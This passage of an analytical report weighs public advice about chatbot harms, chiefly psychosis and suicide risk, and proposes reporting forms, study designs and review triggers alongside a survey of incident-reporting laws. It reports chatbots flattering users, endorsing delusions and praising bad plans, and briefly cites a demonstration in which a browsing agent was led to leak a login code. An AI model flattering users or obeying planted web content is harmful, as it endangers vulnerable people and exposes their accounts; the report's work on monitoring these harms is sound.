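| American Psychological Association, November 2025 | Reports of harm, and a lack of good trials | Public, clinicians, developers, researchers and policymakers | Do not replace therapy with a chatbot, and watch for over-reliance | Small for people with access to care, larger for others |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025 | Demonstrated attacks and the design of language models | Mainly developers | Limit what a deceived system can do | Some lost usefulness |
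| ECRI, January 2026 | Tests and examples of wrong answers | Patients and clinicians | Check medical answers | Minutes or an appointment, depending on the question |
| Østergaard, February 2026 | 38 patients' records | People with severe mental illness, and clinicians | Be cautious | Depends on what "caution" means |
| Dutch data protection authority, February 2026 | Known security flaws | People and organisations using agents | Keep OpenClaw away from sensitive data | Some lost convenience |
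| Workshop published by WHO, March 2026 | Expert discussion | Governments, health systems and industry | Treat AI use as a public mental health concern | None directly for users |
| Hashad at Chapel Hill, October 2026 | No measured rate of harm | Conference and press | Nothing specific | Mostly worry |
| GAO, November 2026 | Survey figures and experts' warnings | Congress | Nothing of users | None |

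As far as their published statements show, the advisers have set no dates for reviewing their advice to users, though Common Sense Media does show when it last updated its assessment of mental health support. The lack of a review date matters little for the advice about a secret word, which will still be sensible in ten years, but it matters much more for advice based on tests of chatbots that their makers have since replaced.

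The FBI had less statistical evidence than Common Sense Media but gave advice that is easier to justify. Suppose that agreeing on a secret word takes a family five minutes, worth about $5 to them. If a successful scam would take $10,000 and the word stops half of such scams, the advice is worth following if the family's chance of losing the money without it is above one in 1,000. The FBI does not need to know whether voice cloning has increased total fraud. The advice would do some good even if no criminal ever used the software, because the word also protects against an impostor who relies on a bad phone line.

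Advice to give up emotional support from chatbots has none of these advantages. Its supporters need evidence about what happens to people who stop, and nobody has that evidence.

Specific advice also needs less evidence because it makes a smaller claim. Brave's demonstration is enough to justify telling people to log out of their email before an agent browses unfamiliar websites. Other researchers could repeat the attack, and coincidence could not explain a login code appearing on Reddit. The demonstration resembles the medical anecdotes that Aronson and Hauben regard as definitive. But a single demonstration can't show how often criminals use the method. A company that follows Gartner's advice to block AI browsers gives up all their benefits, so it would want to know more about real attacks before blocking them for long.

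### Who should speak

Clinicians are the first to see details that no survey captures. But they see only people who became ill, and they usually cannot publish enough about a patient for others to check the story. A warning that goes viral can also advance a clinician's career. Clinicians answer to licensing boards and to colleagues, who may disagree with them. Karthik Sarma works in the same psychiatry department as Sakata, and UCSF Magazine ran an interview with him under the headline *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, followed by the answer "Probably not".

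A professional body can bring together people who know about therapy, statistics and software, and its members will complain if it embarrasses them. But it also has an interest in the outcome, because therapists compete with chatbots for some patients. In its advisory the APA asks policymakers to fund the training and retention of mental health professionals, which may well be good policy. The APA would still be more convincing if it said what evidence would persuade it that a chatbot can safely do part of a therapist's job.

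Campaigners are often quicker and less afraid of companies. Public Citizen was right about aspirin and Reye's syndrome while the American Academy of Pediatrics was asking for a delay. However, campaigners answer mainly to their donors and the press, and an organisation that exists to fight a harm has little reason to announce that the harm is small. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, joined what was then called the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition to "combat the unique threat AI poses to human psychological health", so the coalition had settled part of its conclusion before doing the research. It later improved its name by dropping "Harms".

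Government agencies can demand data, and they answer to legislatures and courts. They are the natural advisers on fraud and computer security because victims report directly to them. However, politics can distort their advice, as the White House announcement about paracetamol showed. Agencies also find it harder than bloggers do to admit mistakes.

AI companies have the most information and the best way to reach users. OpenAI can see how long a conversation has lasted and advise the user during it, which no health agency can do. In August 2025 it began reminding ChatGPT users to take breaks during long sessions, and later that month it admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That admission deserves more weight than most company statements because OpenAI had a commercial reason not to make it. The same commercial interest is a reason to give its reassurances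 less weight. The threat of lawsuits doesn't fully correct this bias, since it can also lead companies to issue vague disclaimers that protect them without helping users.

For advice on chatbots and psychosis, it would probably be best for clinicians to supply the cases, a health agency or professional body to write the advice, and companies to show it to the users concerned. An adviser with a financial interest can still be right, but should not be the only one to decide what the evidence means.

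### Speaking alone or waiting for a panel

The history of thalidomide is the best argument for raising a concern alone. In mid-November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz telephoned the manufacturer to say he suspected the drug was deforming babies, and a few days later he raised it at a medical meeting. The company withdrew the drug in Germany before the end of the month, after a newspaper reported the suspicion. If Lenz had waited three months for a committee to agree, more pregnant women would have taken the drug.

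William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* that December. He reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general, and asked whether other doctors had seen the same. His letter was very short, but it included the comparison that Sakata's post lacked.

McBride's later career is an argument for waiting. He became convinced that Debendox, a drug for morning sickness, also caused birth defects, and his warning had more influence than it deserved because he had been right once before. The manufacturer stopped selling Debendox in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits, although the evidence did not support his claim, and American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. In 1993 an Australian tribunal struck McBride off the medical register for scientific fraud in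 related animal research.

There is also a statistical reason to wait. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call it the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper: if many people can each act alone, the one who acts will often be the one who has most overestimated the benefits. Suppose 20 psychiatrists see similar reports and each decides independently whether a warning is justified. If chatbots are harmless, each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to warn. If chatbots are harmful, each has a 30% chance of rightly deciding to warn, since the early evidence is thin. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general:

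| Rule for issuing a warning | Chance of a false alarm if chatbots are harmless | Chance of a warning if chatbots are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Any one psychiatrist may warn | 64% | Over 99% |
| At least three must agree | 8% | 96% |
| A majority of the 20 must agree | Almost 0% | 2% |

Letting any one psychiatrist issue a warning produces many false alarms, while requiring a majority makes it almost certain that a real harm will be missed. Requiring three to agree avoids most of both errors. Real psychiatrists read the same news stories and make the same mistakes, so agreement among three of them is less reliable than the table indicates. But a real panel would do better than the table's last row, because its members can show one another evidence before they vote.

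A clinician with a worrying series of cases should therefore spend a few days phoning colleagues at other hospitals before giving public advice. The clinician can publicly ask straight away whether others have seen the same thing, provided the request gives the number of patients and mentions other possible causes. If nobody replies, that is weak evidence against the link. If two other hospitals have similar cases, the clinicians can issue narrow advice together and leave the longer document to a professional body.

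### Too late, or exaggerated

Some people think the advice about chatbots and mental health came too late. Østergaard published an editorial in August 2023 asking whether chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, and the APA's advisory appeared 27 months later. In between, in February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, spoke at Chapel Hill. According to SmarterArticles, Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, argued there that research and policy must move faster together so that the world does not repeat its experience with social media. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* praises the APA's advisory and describes "growing urgency". Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, makes a similar appeal to Congress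 in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*.

Others think that the warnings exaggerate a rare harm. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* says only that chatbots "may have caused" AI psychosis "in a small number of cases". Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he adds that nobody knows for sure. Similar fears have a long history. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a 1941 study in which an American paediatrician concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. On this view, Murthy's comparison with social media takes the harm of social media for granted, when researchers still disagree about how much it has done.

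The sceptics are right that a disturbing story about a new technology spreads easily whether or not the harm is common, although radio is an imperfect comparison because listeners could not converse with it. They are also right that alarm about psychosis may distract from less dramatic problems that affect more people. Sarma, for example, describes a colleague's patient with health anxiety who asked ChatGPT about the same symptom 20 times a day. Each answer was reasonable, but the repetition may have made her anxiety worse.

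Whether the advice came too late depends on the advice. In 2023 Østergaard had a plausible mechanism and no confirmed cases, which justified research but hardly a public warning. By June 2025 *The New York Times* had described several people who became delusional while using ChatGPT. Telling people with psychotic illness to keep their sessions short would have been reasonable then, but nobody on the list above addressed them directly until Østergaard did eight months later. On the earlier illustrative figures, with a 30% probability of harm, that delay meant an average loss of about 130 months of healthy life per 100,000 people the advice would have addressed. The sceptics have a stronger case against the broadest statements. No published evidence yet supports calling the situation an emergency for the whole population, or telling every teenager to stop confiding in chatbots without offering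 them someone else to talk to.

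## Collecting the data to confirm or withdraw advice

Østergaard has called for three kinds of research on chatbots and delusions: case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure how volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity change when they talk to a chatbot. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says he is "quite certain" that there is a causal link but that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. Such studies could show whether and how chatbots do harm. To decide whether to keep its provisional advice, an agency also needs to know how often the harm occurs, which these studies would not show.

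### From reports to a rate

To turn reports into a rate, researchers need a standard report form so that cases from different hospitals are comparable. They also need to know how many people used the chatbot and what happened to similar people who didn't, and they need to start following both groups before anyone falls ill.

Suppose a group of clinics asks 10,000 patients with psychotic illness about chatbot use at a routine visit and follows them for a year. Of the 2,000 who use chatbots heavily, 500 (25%) relapse, compared with 1,600 (20%) of the other 8,000. The difference of five percentage points amounts to 100 extra relapses among the heavy users. Without the comparison group, the clinics couldn't tell whether 25% was unusually high. They ask about chatbot use at the start because some people begin using a chatbot heavily when they are already becoming ill.

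Heavy users may be lonelier or sleep worse than other patients, which could explain a difference in relapse rates. Clinics could avoid this problem with a trial that advises a random half of their patients to keep sessions short and checks whether that half relapses less. Such a trial exposes nobody to extra risk, and it could also measure what patients lose by following the advice. But if only one patient in ten followed the advice, the average effect would shrink to a tenth, and the trial would need roughly 100 times as many patients.

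The size of study required depends on how common the harm is. These figures assume two equal groups, one year of follow-up and an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the conventional 5% level:

| Rise to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Relapses, from 20% to 25% | 1,100 |
| Relapses, from 20% to 22% | 6,500 |
| Relapses, from 20% to 21% | 25,600 |
| First episodes of psychosis, from 26.6 to 53.2 per 100,000 | 88,000 |

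A few large hospitals could run the first study. The last study would need national health registers or an AI company's cooperation. An agency will therefore probably learn whether its advice suits people who are already ill long before it learns whether chatbots endanger anyone else.

Under the earlier illustrative figures, advice to avoid long sessions is worth its burden only if it prevents more than 100 relapses among the 10,000 people who follow it. The agency can therefore define a "meaningful" rise as one of more than one percentage point.

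### Harms alleged in 71 news articles

Most of what the public knows about these harms comes from the news. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Hudon and colleagues (2026) searched Google News for articles about specific people whose mental health worsened around the time they used generative AI. They screened the first 100 results for each query and kept articles in English or French from outlets with editorial oversight. Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, and these covered 36 cases. Two people coded each article.

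Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 described admission to a psychiatric hospital. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the 71 articles and Character.AI in ten. Among articles that gave both age and severity, 19 of the 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults.

The abstract calls the 61 "cases", but there were only 36 cases, so the figures count articles. A death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The figures therefore can't show that suicide is the most common harm, or that chatbots are deadlier for teenagers. Lawsuits probably explain part of the pattern. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and a lawsuit gives reporters names, documents and chat transcripts. Families are also more likely to sue over a death than over temporary distress.

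The publication dates also don't show whether harm is growing. All 71 articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, although the search went back to November 2022. Growing harm could explain that pattern, but so could growing press interest or a search engine that ranks recent stories higher.

The study is most useful for showing what reports leave out. In 38 of the 71 articles, the person's psychiatric history was unknown or unreported. Of the 61 articles coded for length of use, 32 did not give it. Only four of the 71 mentioned any other explanation for what had happened. Hudon and colleagues present their results as hypotheses about a possible risk and call for formal safety monitoring.

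### A minimum report

A standard form could fill most of these gaps with seven fields:

| Field | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | Name and version, or the dates and times of the conversations | A fault may affect only one version. Many users don't know theirs, but the company can look it up from the time |
| Hours of use | Hours a day in the month before the harm, and in a normal month | More harm with heavier use would support a causal link. A sudden rise may also be an early symptom |
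| Earlier illness | Past diagnoses and episodes, with "none" kept separate from "not asked" | It shows whether the case is evidence of worsening or of a new illness, which justify different advice |
| Sleep and drugs | Sleep in the previous two weeks, alcohol and drug use, changes in medication | These are the most likely other causes |
| Log excerpt | The passage where the belief or plan first appears, the messages around it, and whether the full log survives | It shows who introduced the idea and how the chatbot responded |
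| Outcome | What happened, when it began, and whether a clinician confirmed it | Assessors can separate a hospital admission from a relative's worry |
| What happened when use stopped | The date, any treatment that began around then, and whether symptoms returned with use | Improvement is weak evidence if the patient started an antipsychotic the same day |

The form should not ask whether the chatbot caused the harm, because most people who fill it in will already have decided. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a suitable term for what they report, "digital adverse event", which means a harmful outcome that follows interaction with a digital system, whether or not the system caused it. The paper sorts these events by type of symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and features of the system. People filing reports can supply most of this, but assessors should judge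 the mechanism after reading the log.

Reports of other AI harms need different fields. If an AI agent leaks a password, investigators need to know which accounts the agent could reach and which page it was reading.

### What each source misses

In Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, the argument is that health providers are probably the best source of representative data.

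Hospital data cover patients who would never contact a journalist or a support group. Clinicians would learn more than the Danish and Vanderbilt searches revealed if they asked every psychiatric patient the same questions about chatbots.

| Source | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident monitor | News stories, grouped into events with AI-generated summaries | Harms that no journalist covered, and a count of people |
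| Support-group forms | Detailed accounts from users and relatives | People who have never heard of the group, and people who stayed well |
| Clinical records | Diagnoses, treatment and outcomes | People who never saw a doctor, and most details of chatbot use |
| Company data | Numbers of users, hours, messages and model versions | Diagnoses, sleep, drugs and most of what happens after the user logs off |

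Counting entries in the OECD monitor would be a poor way to track harm, because one entry may concern a single death and another a study of thousands of patients. The monitor is still useful for finding cases that deserve a proper report.

Clinical trials are more careful but usually small. Reiter describes one in which 100 patients used a Google medical chatbot before an appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a session, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. With none stopped in 100, the true rate of sessions that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

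Hospitals know who fell ill and AI companies know how people used their chatbots, but neither has much of the other's information. Linking their records would be more useful than collecting more of either kind. With patients' consent, a company could send researchers each person's weekly hours of use and model versions, and the researchers could match these to hospital admissions without reading any conversations.

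### What the law requires in December 2026

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four common themes in these laws, and reporting harms to an authority is not one of them. The themes are telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to suicidal users, and stopping chatbots from posing as professionals.

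California comes closest to collecting this data. Its 2025 law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Companies don't have to report delusions. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data, but the figures could mislead because they count referrals rather than harms. If 1,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts, a company that detects 90% of them will report 900 referrals and one that detects 30% will report 300, so the second company would look safer because it detected fewer of the users at risk.

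California enacted Adam's Law in September 2026, naming it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. According to the text on CalMatters (2026), companies that let children use their chatbots must allow outsiders to report child safety incidents to them from July 2027, and the state's attorney general must open a complaints channel for consumers by January 2028. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, but it does not have to tell the state.

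From July 2027, the law will require children's accounts to default to a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, with no memory of past conversations. Researchers could compare the change in self-harm among Californian teenagers after that date with the change in states without such limits, although other new laws will take effect around the same time.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems to national authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. They have 15 days, or ten if someone may have died (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover (Orrick's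 *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). An ordinary chatbot is probably not high-risk anyway, since the category mostly covers uses such as hiring and policing.

The other duty, which already applies, is in Article 55 of the Act. It requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. A suicide could qualify, but the company first has to accept that its system contributed.

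Two American laws on the most advanced models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require reports of "critical safety incidents", but they focus on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Separate suicides over several months would not meet that definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the laws' reporting deadlines and who receives the reports.

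| Law | What companies report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California companion chatbot law, from July 2027 | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention | The data, online |
| Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | No individual harms; a summary of each safety audit | Attorney general | A high-level audit summary |
| EU duty for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | No routine publication of reports |
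| EU duty for the most powerful models, since August 2025 | Serious incidents | AI Office | No routine publication of reports |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Individual reports are exempt from public records law; annual summaries begin in January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Individual reports are exempt from disclosure; annual summaries begin in 2028 |

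So as of December 2026, none of these American laws requires a company to tell an authority that an adult became delusional while using its chatbot. The European duty might require this, but outsiders could not use the reports to check an agency's advice.

### Why signals about AI expire

A signal about a chatbot may no longer apply after the company changes the model, and the public may not know about the change. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals cannot always tell when a supplier has updated a model. They recommend checking related models when one has a fault, because many models are trained on similar data in similar ways.

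It therefore helps to record the chatbot's behaviour behind a harm as well as the model version. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model for three kinds of document and finds a few omissions in each. The hospital has to combine these findings to notice that the model fails when the input is too long. Reports from the public could hide a common fault in the same way. A delusion, a crash diet and a reckless investment may look unrelated until someone notices that the chatbot praised a bad plan in each case.

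If only one version of a model has the fault, the agency can withdraw its advice once nobody uses that version. If the fault is a general tendency to agree with delusions, the agency should keep the advice at least until the new model has passed a test. Researchers could test the model by replaying the conversations from the original reports, as in *DelusionEval*. Passing would be encouraging but insufficient, since a new model may fail in ways the old conversations do not reveal.

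Retiring a model can also cause distress. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. An agency that withdraws its warning about a retired model's flattery might therefore need new advice for people who depended on that model.

Each piece of advice should state which chatbot versions the evidence concerns, as well as a review date. Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment whenever an update "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. The same test could trigger an early review of the advice, but its weakness is that the company decides which changes are material.

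### When to widen, narrow or withdraw advice

For advice that people with psychotic illness keep their sessions short, the published triggers might be:

| Change | Example trigger |
|---|---|
| Advise everyone to take breaks | A controlled study finds that heavy use at least doubles the rate of new psychosis in people with no history of it |
| Extend the advice to another product | Its model endorses delusions in replayed conversations as often as the model in the original reports |
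| Limit the advice to certain products | Clinics that question every patient find extra relapses only among users of one company's models |
| Limit the advice to night-time use | Relapses rise among people who use chatbots at night, but not among equally heavy daytime users |
| Withdraw the advice | A study rules out a rise in relapses of more than one percentage point, or the probability of harm falls below the action threshold |

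The first trigger leads only to advice about breaks because, on the earlier illustrative figures, telling everyone to give up emotional talk would do more harm than good even if the link were certain.

Whether a study that finds no significant harm justifies withdrawing advice depends partly on the study's size. Suppose the agency starts with a 30% probability that long sessions cause harm, and its action threshold is 20%. If the harm would be a five-percentage-point rise in relapses, a study with 1,100 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting it. If that study finds no significant rise, the probability of harm falls to about 8%, and the agency should withdraw the advice. With only 400 patients in each group, the chance of detecting the rise is about 40%. The same result would lower the probability of harm only to about 21%, so the agency should keep the advice.

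The agency should not confirm or withdraw advice just because voluntary reports rise or fall, since news coverage may cause either change. It also needs a rule for missed review dates. Burdensome advice should lapse if nobody renews it, because people are giving something up on evidence that no one has rechecked. Advice to take breaks can stay, with the date of its last review.

When an agency withdraws advice, it should say whether the suspicion was wrong or the product has changed. If the product has changed, the advice may still apply to anyone running an old model on their own computer. A company that displayed the original advice in its app can show the withdrawal to the same users.

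### Privacy, burden and control of the data

Chat logs contain some of the most private things people write, often about relatives who never agreed to have them shared. If users believe that researchers or officials may read their conversations, some will stop confiding in chatbots, and a suicidal person may then confide in nobody. The minimum report reduces this danger by asking for only an excerpt, from which the reporter can remove names. The patient or clinician can keep the full log and show it to an assessor only if the case turns out to be important. To calculate most rates, researchers need hours of use and model versions but not the text of conversations. Even without names, an excerpt may identify its writer to someone who knows them.

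Clinicians report only a small fraction of drug reactions. They may say they have no time for another form, and a long one would make underreporting worse. But psychiatrists ask about earlier illness, sleep, drugs and outcome anyway, so the extra work is mostly asking about the chatbot. An agency could also accept a two-line report and ask for the remaining details only when several similar cases arrive. Companies could report deaths and hospital admissions individually and everything else as monthly totals, since individual reports on more than a million troubled conversations a week would be too many to be useful.

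The hardest objection is that companies control the data and have reasons not to share them. Reiter notes that they treat usage data and user feedback as commercially sensitive. A company that searches hard for harm will also find more of it, and may look worse than a competitor that never checks. Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by setting common definitions and having independent auditors measure how many known cases each company's system detects. Keeping individual reports secret may be justified if it encourages candour, but publishing totals by model version would reveal little about any user and would let outsiders check whether a harm is becoming more common.

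Researchers can also start before the companies share data. ChatGPT users can download their own conversation history, and a hospital could ask patients to share the dates and times of their messages. Volunteers would not be typical of all users, so their data would not replace the companies' data, but it would be enough to begin the smallest study in the table above, with 1,100 people in each group.
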